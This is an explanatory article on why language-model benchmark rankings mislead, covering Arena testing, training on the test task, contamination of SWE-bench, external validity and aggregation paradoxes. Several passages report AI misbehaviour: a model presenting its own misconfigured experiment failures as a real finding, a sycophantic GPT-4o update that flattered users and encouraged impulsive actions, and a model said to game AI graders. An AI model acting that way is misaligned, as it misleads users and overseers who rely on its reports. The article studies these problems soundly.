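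The operators consider such gains legitimate. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes choosing a lucky score from choosing a version that people prefer, and says that helping developers find the preferred version is part of a benchmark's job. In a statement reported by The Decoder, they called it positive if early testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. But a version that Arena voters prefer may lead partly because of something specific to the Arena, such as a tone that does well in short conversations. New votes correct for luck but not for this advantage. The operators have promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, they will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive, but this addresses only the luck.

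Private testing also gives developers more of the prompts that Arena users write, and developers can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts like those on the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena points out that a language model judges the responses on ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show how much the training would raise a score based on human votes.

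### Training on the test task

The Arena data raised one score much more than others because it resembled the test that produced that score. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the term *training on the test task* for any practice that applies knowledge of a test during training. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

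All of this can happen without the model seeing the test itself. Researchers call it *contamination* when a benchmark's own questions or answers get into the training data. Training on the test task without contamination is like practising on past exam papers without having seen this year's. Such practice can teach a pupil something useful, but it can also raise their exam result by much more than it improves their knowledge of the subject.

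Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They separated models released before November 2023 from newer ones because developers began to report preparing models for such tests at about that time. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

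The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and no significant difference remained between the two groups. Individual models also changed rank. On GSM8K they moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21.

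Other experiments tested whether preparation could produce the original gap. When the researchers fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, those copies gained a lead similar to the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning all the copies removed this lead.

The researchers also changed the format of the questions. In ARC Challenge, which consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the evaluator normally checks which of four possible continuations the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models lost their lead on that test.

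Memorised answers therefore probably don't explain most of the lead on MMLU. The newer models had become better at multiple choice, but the evidence doesn't show that they knew more. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics examples can teach a model some mathematics as well as the format. The newer models may have had a real lead in mathematics that the older ones could quickly close.

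### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect or forbid training on the test task, so they recommend giving every model the same preparation before comparing scores. They compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

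Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on a larger scale, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then scored each one on that benchmark's test questions. They also scored the original models.

| | Without preparation | After the same preparation |
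|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average Kendall's tau between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Average Kendall's tau between perplexity and benchmark rankings | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Share of variance in the first principal component | 70% | 86% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. If there are no ties, two benchmarks with a tau of 0.52 put 76% of model pairs in the same order, and two with a tau of 0.76 put 88% in the same order. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in preparation, and one general factor describes the prepared models better than the original ones.

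Perplexity also matched the benchmark rankings more closely after fine-tuning. For base models, even perplexity measured before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, probably because that training tends to improve benchmark scores while making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

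The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so rankings of models closer in size would probably agree less, even after equal preparation. This range can't explain why agreement rose, though, because the same models were tested on the same benchmarks both times. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the results apply to benchmarks on which fine-tuning works.

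Suitable training data can be hard to find, and the choice of data can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16 percentage points. They propose using reinforcement learning instead, in two steps:

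1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. The model answers the benchmark's questions many times, and training rewards the answer it gives most often to each one. This step uses no answer key.

With this preparation, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Training on the test's own questions does not seem to invalidate the test, because when Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a benchmark, the models did almost as well on the other half.

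Equal preparation also changed comparisons between base models and versions that other researchers had trained to reason. In published results, versions of one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model led the base model by 27 percentage points on average, but almost none of this lead remained after equal preparation. A small Llama model scored 0.6% on a mathematics test and its trained version scored 50.0%; after preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The published scores may come from different test settings, which could account for some of the original gaps. Versions that had learned from the answers of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead after equal preparation.

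In one comparison, the reinforcement-learning method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long. The reinforcement-learning method doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where the most common answer is a poor guide to the right one. It can also fail badly if the model skips the first step. One model that skipped it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time on a set of medical cases.

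### Potential and the model as shipped

Testing models after equal preparation measures their potential, which may differ from how well they work as released. Someone who uses a chatbot to check their tax return will not fine-tune it first. If model A gives better answers today and model B would give better ones after training, that person should choose A, even if A leads only because its developer prepared it for such questions.

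Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend direct testing for models that people will use unchanged. They consider potential more relevant to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents, or to a developer deciding which unfinished model to keep training. They also doubt that users can avoid the problem by picking a benchmark close to their own task, because benchmarks of the same skill often rank models differently when the models haven't been equally prepared, and no benchmark matches a real application exactly.

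Equal preparation may also improve developers' incentives, since a developer gains little by preparing a model for a test if the evaluators will prepare its rivals too. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a contest with no Nash equilibrium (a state in which no developer can do better by changing strategy alone). It also proves that, under mild conditions, equal preparation creates exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank by their underlying quality.

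Preparing models equally is difficult in practice because many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models easily. The evidence for equal preparation comes from open models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is uncertain how much the leading models' rankings would change.

### Contamination and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

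Equal preparation also does little to correct for contamination, because practising on similar questions doesn't give other models the answers that one model has memorised. Contamination was one of two reasons OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had released in August 2024. In each of its 500 tasks, a model is given a real problem report from an open-source Python project and has to change the code, which is then checked by hidden tests.

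OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of solving the problem. For example, the tests for one task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned. Other tests checked for features the task had not asked for.

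The audit covered the hardest tasks, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%, so differences in real skill could do little more to change the ranking among the leading models.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. All three sometimes reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such leaks.

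The flawed tests increased the advantage a model could get from contamination. A model that was trained on the original fix can supply a detail that the task leaves out, while an equally capable model that wasn't has to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unstated parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. The audit is a reason to distrust the old ranking, but it can't be used to correct it because OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model had gained from that exposure.

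OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its checks had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That month, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after an audit found that about 30% of those tasks were broken (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). The Decoder reports that OpenAI named no replacement this time and called for new benchmarks built by experienced developers.

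## Whether benchmark rankings predict behaviour in use

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and no leaked answers tests a model only on its own questions. *External validity* is the extent to which a benchmark result holds outside the benchmark. Someone who picks a photo classifier for a wildlife survey because it leads a benchmark is assuming that it will also label new photographs accurately, which is the same criterion applied to new data. They are also assuming that accurate labels will improve the survey, whose quality is a separate criterion.

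A benchmark can fail to predict how well models perform in use, how they rank, or both. Suppose model A scores 90% on a benchmark and model B scores 80%. If A then gets 60% of cases right at work and B gets 50%, the benchmark scores were 30 points too high, but the ranking was correct. If A gets 80% right and B gets 85%, the scores were much closer to performance at work, but the ranking was wrong. A correct ranking is what someone needs to choose between models, but deciding whether to hand a job to AI at all requires knowing how well the model will perform.

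### New photographs for old classifiers

The best-known evidence that model rankings can hold on new data comes from image classifiers. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and by the late 2010s researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for most of a decade. Many suspected that the leading models had adapted to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as possible, and did the same for the smaller CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the better ones generally lost less. This suggests that years of tuning to the old images did not cause the fall, because the newest models should then have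 lost the most.

Much of the fall on ImageNet came from how the researchers chose the new images. They had matched old and new images by the share of annotators who agreed that the label fit the image. With only a few annotators per image, some ambiguous pictures got a high share by luck, so the new set was harder than it looked. This is regression to the mean again. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020) corrected for it and found that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

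A general increase in difficulty lowers scores without changing their order. Suppose each model has a skill s, the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a model gets an image right if its skill exceeds the difficulty. If the new images are all harder by d, then

- accuracy on the old images = Φ(s)
- accuracy on the new images = Φ(s − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Φ always rises with s, so no value of d can change the order. Two models with accuracies of 90% and 80% on the old images have skills of 1.28 and 0.84. If d is 0.4, they get 81% and 67% of the new images right. Both scores fall, and the gap widens from 10 points to 14, much like the pattern that Recht and colleagues found.

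Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted accuracies on this scale of s for many pairs of datasets. The points usually fell close to a straight line, including for satellite images and wildlife photographs taken in new places. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a larger change by building ImageNot, a dataset with as many categories as ImageNet but different ones, and with noisy images from the web. They retrained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. This supports using ImageNet rank to choose a design to retrain, but it doesn't show that a model that has already been trained will keep its rank on unfamiliar data.

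A ranking can change between a benchmark and use if the models rely to different degrees on something that differs between the two. Suppose classifier A recognises cows partly by the grass around them. It gets 95% of cows right on grass and 50% elsewhere, while classifier B gets 85% right everywhere. If 90% of the cows in the benchmark stand on grass, A leads by 90.5% to 85%. On a farm where half the cows stand on grass and half on concrete, B leads by 85% to 72.5%. No single difficulty score can describe this change, because the concrete makes the task harder only for A.

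Later studies found such cases in real data. Miller and colleagues had already reported an exception, Camelyon17, in which a model looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Accuracy on familiar hospitals did not reliably predict accuracy on the new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found several datasets where models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests that earlier studies missed this because they compared models that were too alike. *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) adapted models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% to six practical tasks, such as identifying animals in images from automatic cameras. On several of the tasks, the models with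 higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's tests of language models on two strategy video games. Slay the Spire came out almost ten years ago, so the models know a lot about it, while its sequel came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. It won more often in the sequel because that game's hardest setting is easier, not because it had become better at unfamiliar games. The best human players also win more often in the sequel, about 95% of the time compared with 85%. We can learn little about a model by comparing its results on two tests unless we also know how hard each test is.

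### Patches that maintainers would merge

Passing tests and being useful are different criteria, even on the same tasks. To solve a task in SWE-bench Verified, a model only has to pass the hidden tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks something the tests don't cover.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would not have merged about half of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that passed SWE-bench's tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

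Maintainers also reject some good work, so METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR had the maintainers review human-written changes as a baseline. If they accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI ones, for example, the adjusted rate for the AI changes would be 50%. The summary reports that the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score. A model that scores 60% on the benchmark might therefore produce mergeable changes for about 30 to 36% of the tasks.

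Reviewers rejected changes for reasons including poor code quality and broken code elsewhere in the project, and some changes failed at their main purpose despite passing the tests. Unlike a human programmer, the models had no chance to respond to comments, and METR does not regard the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current models.

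The study is strong evidence that the benchmark overstated the models' performance, but much weaker evidence that it ranked them wrongly. If every model lost half its score, the ranking would stay the same. daily.dev mentions that merge rates may have improved more slowly than benchmark scores, though the evidence for this is weaker. If so, the newer models' lead would be smaller in the maintainers' judgement than on the benchmark, but they might still lead. If the 296 changes were divided equally among five models, each would have about 59, and a merge rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The study could therefore detect a large reversal in the ranking, but not a swap between two models a few points apart.

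### Epoch's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from the work its own staff do, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of experiments. Mantell and Stewart write that each model had its own workspace and Google account, got about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

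*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch graded AI models' work with a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised all their submissions if an employee had handed them in.

The mistakes help explain why meeting 65% of the requirements is worth less than doing 65% of the job. If a report meets 13 of 20 requirements, someone still has to find the seven it doesn't meet. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however many other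 requirements it met. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style from many examples, it included too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart.

The models' order on the work tasks only roughly matched their order on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the index that month, but the two tied on the work tasks. The tasks included coding, so Fable's lead in software engineering may have made up the difference. Larger benchmark gaps did show up in the work tasks. Open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks, and the best of them trailed the leaders by 11 points on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

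Eleven work tasks are too few to test the finer order on the index. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 6 points. A three-point difference on the index also corresponds to about 6 percentage points on a benchmark where scores rise as slowly with ability as they do on WeirdML. A tie on the work tasks is therefore compatible with the order on the index.

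In November, Epoch repeated its test with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, and Astra soon matched it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for an employee. The top score on the index had risen by five points in a few weeks, but the result was the same as before. A pass mark doesn't show progress below it, though. A model that went from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 90% would save its users much more work and still fail.

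Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The reported failures therefore cover only the tasks that remain, and models could probably take over a larger share of Epoch's work than the reports suggest.

### Medical exams and patients

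METR and Epoch found that benchmark scores overstate how well a model will do at work. In medicine, there is some evidence that scores also poorly predict which model will do better. MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, cite Alaa and colleagues (2025) as finding that MedQA scores correlate only weakly with models' clinical performance.

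A medical exam question usually contains the relevant facts and a short list of answers, one of which is right. A real patient record can run to many pages, omit something important and include many irrelevant details. A model can therefore do well on the exam and still miss the relevant line in a patient's notes. If the correlation between exam scores and clinical performance were 0.3, and both followed a normal distribution, the model with the better exam score would do better in the clinic in only 60% of pairs of models.

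Alaa and colleagues used real clinical data, but they presented their experiments as a proof of concept in a paper arguing that medical benchmarks need this kind of check. Alaa also co-wrote the paper that cites the result. The result is good evidence that a hospital should not choose a model by its MedQA score alone, but it is not enough to estimate how often that choice would be wrong. That will depend on the hospital's tasks and on how similar the candidate models are.

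### The software around the model

Agent rankings can change when users run the models in different software. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the program that tracks its progress, gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 agent benchmarks to see which rankings would hold under other conditions. It measured *reliability*, the share of the variance in measured standings that comes from differences expected to persist. Reliability ranges from 0 to 1, and its square root is the correlation between measured and true standings.

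The rankings of complete systems, each a model in a specific scaffold, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. For the models themselves, reliability was between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark. A company that buys a finished agent can therefore trust the agent's ranking on tasks like those in the benchmark. The ranking is a much less reliable guide for a company that plans to put the same model into its own software, because some models suit one scaffold better than another.

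Longer tests do little to help. As the number of tasks grows, luck with the tasks averages out, but the match between models and scaffolds does not. The reliability of a ranking of models can't exceed

- V / (V + W/n)

where V is the variance between models that holds in every scaffold, W is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds tested. If V and W are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.91 with ten. Of the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues took from one large leaderboard, six had only two scaffolds and the others had three. They estimate that even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of these model rankings by at most 0.097.

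A ranking is a better guide to agentic tasks in general when the same number of tasks is spread over more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a ranking from one benchmark has a reliability of about 0.44 for this purpose, and that using nine benchmarks raises it to 0.75. The corresponding correlations are 0.66 and 0.87. If models' standings are normally distributed, one benchmark would put about 73% of pairs of models in the right order, and nine would put about 83% in the right order.

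"Agentic tasks in general" here means tasks like those that benchmark designers write. Hardy and colleagues also compare their estimates of the models' general standing with results on four benchmarks they left out of the analysis. They point out that such a comparison tests whether a ranking carries over to other benchmarks, but does not establish that it holds in every real use.

### Fitting a benchmark to preferences

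If a benchmark ranks models in the wrong order for some purpose, one remedy is to count its questions differently. Gutierrez and colleagues start from a ranking of models by some preference, such as how helpful people find them, and look for weights on the questions that reproduce it. Each model's new score s is the sum of the weights of the questions it answered correctly. For every pair in which the preference ranking puts model i above model j, the method adds a penalty to a total that it then minimises:

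- penalty = ln(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The penalty is 0.13 if model i leads by two points, 0.69 if the two models tie and 2.13 if model i trails by two points. Questions that the preferred models tend to get right therefore gain weight, and questions that don't distinguish them from the other models lose weight.

Gutierrez and colleagues used answers from more than 4,000 open models to about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and graduate-level science. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested those weights on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table gives Spearman's rho between each benchmark ranking of these large models and the preference ranking, with the programs that supplied the preferences in brackets.

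| Preference ranking | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

With equal weights, the benchmarks barely predicted which large models the programs would rank higher. For the first ranking, they ordered 54% of pairs correctly, hardly better than guessing, and the learned weights raised this to 78%. Prediction was difficult partly because very large models resemble one another. The correlation with equal weights rose from 0.15 to 0.33 when the test included every model with at least 30 billion parameters.

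However, the ratings came from three *reward models* (ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA) rather than from people. Reward models are programs trained to predict which answer a judge would prefer, and these three rated answers to a separate set of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. The two helpfulness rankings also gave very different results. For the second, learned weights did no better than picking the single task that agreed best with the preferences. The two programs trained to recognise helpfulness evidently give high scores to somewhat different things, so weights that suit one may not suit the other.

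The method also needs a lot of data, about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions if researchers choose them without special care. An experiment that picked the training models with hindsight needed only 20 models, so a better way of choosing them could greatly reduce the number needed. A hospital or law firm could then rank a few dozen models by its own staff's preferences and use the weights to predict where a new one would rank, though the quality of those preferences would limit the quality of the prediction.

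### When people prefer flattery

People's preferences are another criterion, and they can favour a worse answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

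The update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers. People rate an answer moments after reading it. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and start a business may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant, and find out otherwise only months after rating the answer. The trial with users could not catch the fault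 because it measured the same immediate reaction that the training had rewarded.

But people's reactions can also expose faults that benchmarks miss. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch's index, yet Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most user feedback was negative. Users found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what they wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its new models pleasant to work with. People who post their opinions of a new model are not a random sample of its users, but a complaint that the model didn't do what they asked is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

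Mowshowitz considers the model poorly *aligned*, meaning that it doesn't reliably do what its users intend, and thinks it is too good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. But the model came first on GDPx, a benchmark with a separate score for alignment, with 37.6%, four times the previous best. Much of that gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. People use "alignment" to mean both asking permission and understanding a vague request, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

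## What goes wrong when several criteria are merged into one ranking

People choosing a model often want a single ranking that combines coding, honesty, speed and price. That requires a rule for combining the scores, and two reasonable rules can put different models first from the same scores.

### Averages and rescaling

The simplest way to merge criteria is to average each model's scores. Suppose three models take a law exam and a coding test, both marked out of 100. The last column shows each model's average after rescaling each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1.

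| Model | Law exam | Coding test | Average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 70 | 75.5 | 0.63 |
| B | 84 | 62 | 73.0 | 0.90 |
| C | 80 | 30 | 55.0 | 0.00 |

Model A has the highest raw average. Coding scores span 40 points and law scores only 4, so A's 8-point lead over model B in coding outweighs B's 3-point lead in law. Rescaling both sets of scores by their range puts B first, because B's lead is three quarters of the range in law, while A's is only a fifth of the range in coding.

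The rescaled scores also depend on which models are compared. Adding a weak model D, which scores 40 in law and 30 in coding, widens the range in law to 44 points. A's rescaled average rises to 0.97 while B's stays at 0.90, so A ranks first again, although neither model's test results have changed.

Both averages are calculated correctly, but the first counts a point in law as equal to a point in coding, and the second equates the whole range of current scores in the two subjects. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that a common scale does not solve the problem. If points are easier to gain on one test than on another, an average mostly reflects progress on the easier one.

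Dividing each result by a reference model's result removes the units, but the choice of reference can then determine which model ranks first. Suppose computer X runs two programs in 2 and 30 seconds, and computer Y runs them in 4 and 15. Relative to X, Y's times are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower. *How not to lie with statistics*, published in 1986, recommends the geometric mean for such ratios. For two numbers, this is the square root of their product, which here is 1 whichever computer is the reference. The geometric mean therefore rates the computers as equal, although Y finishes both programs in 19 seconds and X takes 32. For someone who runs each program once a day, total time is a better measure.

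### Metrics as voters

Another way to avoid the problem of units is to use only the order of the models on each metric and ignore the size of the differences. Each metric's ranking then counts as one ballot. Under majority rule, model A ranks above model B if A beats B on more metrics than B beats A.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied this rule to results from HELM, a framework from Stanford University that records several metrics for each language model. They used its results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* went into maintenance mode in June 2026 and the models in the study are old, so the results are useful for judging aggregation rules, not for choosing a model. These are the figures for three models on formal logic:

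| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics because it is more accurate and gives shorter answers. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, but GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with the majority of metrics on all three pairs. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, with people as the voters instead of metrics.

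Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of three models and three metrics and counted a subject if any combination produced a cycle, so the figure does not mean that a typical comparison produces one. When they ranked 83 chosen groups of models in each subject by accuracy, time and length, majority rule gave a ranking without cycles in 3,825 of 4,731 cases (81%).

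There is no cycle to worry about when one model leads almost everywhere. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports that LLM-X, from the company Arabic.AI, had the highest mean score and also came first on six of seven benchmarks. It therefore beats every rival by at least six benchmarks to one. (Arabic.AI collaborated on the leaderboard.)

### Average ranks

A common way to avoid cycles is the *Borda count*, which averages each model's ranks across the metrics. In the formal logic example, all three models have an average rank of 2, so the cycle becomes a tie. Many leaderboards instead use the *mean win rate*, the share of a model's comparisons with other models that it wins across all metrics. If there are m models and no ties, a model with average rank r wins (m − r)/(m − 1) of its comparisons, so the two methods always give the same order.

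Average ranks are flawed because adding a third model can change the order of two others. Zhang and Hardt give an example that treats nine tasks as voters and compares three models, P, Q and R, before adding a fourth, S.

| Number of tasks | Order before S joins | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S joins, P and Q each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and tie for first place. Q beats S on all nine tasks, but P beats S on only six, so adding S brings Q to 19 wins out of 27 and P to 16. (The paper gives P 17 wins, but the orders it lists produce 16.) Q is now alone in first place, even though P and Q are in the same order as before on every task and nobody would choose S, since Q is better at everything.

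The same thing happens with real models. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models in high school world history by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down one place on time and left GPT-3.5's place unchanged. In the new overall ranking, GPT-3.5 came fourth and Claude 3 Opus fifth.

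Adding one model reversed the order of at least two of the original 15 models in 44 of the 57 subjects. Many of these reversals may have been far from the top, since 15 models form 105 pairs. Still, a developer could use this effect to raise its flagship relative to its main rival, by entering extra models that the flagship beats on every metric and the rival beats on only some.

### Arrow's theorem

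The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that these faults are not peculiar to majority rule and average ranks. In terms of benchmarks, his theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings by each metric into an overall ranking, using nothing but the order of the models. With at least two metrics and three models, no such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the metrics.
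- *Social ordering*: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every metric puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B, not on where other models stand.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single metric decides the order of every pair, whatever the other metrics show.

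Majority rule fails the social ordering condition because it can produce cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Averaging ranks violates independence because the order of two models can depend on where a third is ranked. Ranking by accuracy alone makes accuracy a dictator, meaning that it determines the order regardless of the other criteria. Listing the models alphabetically violates weak Pareto because it can place a model above one that beats it on every criterion.

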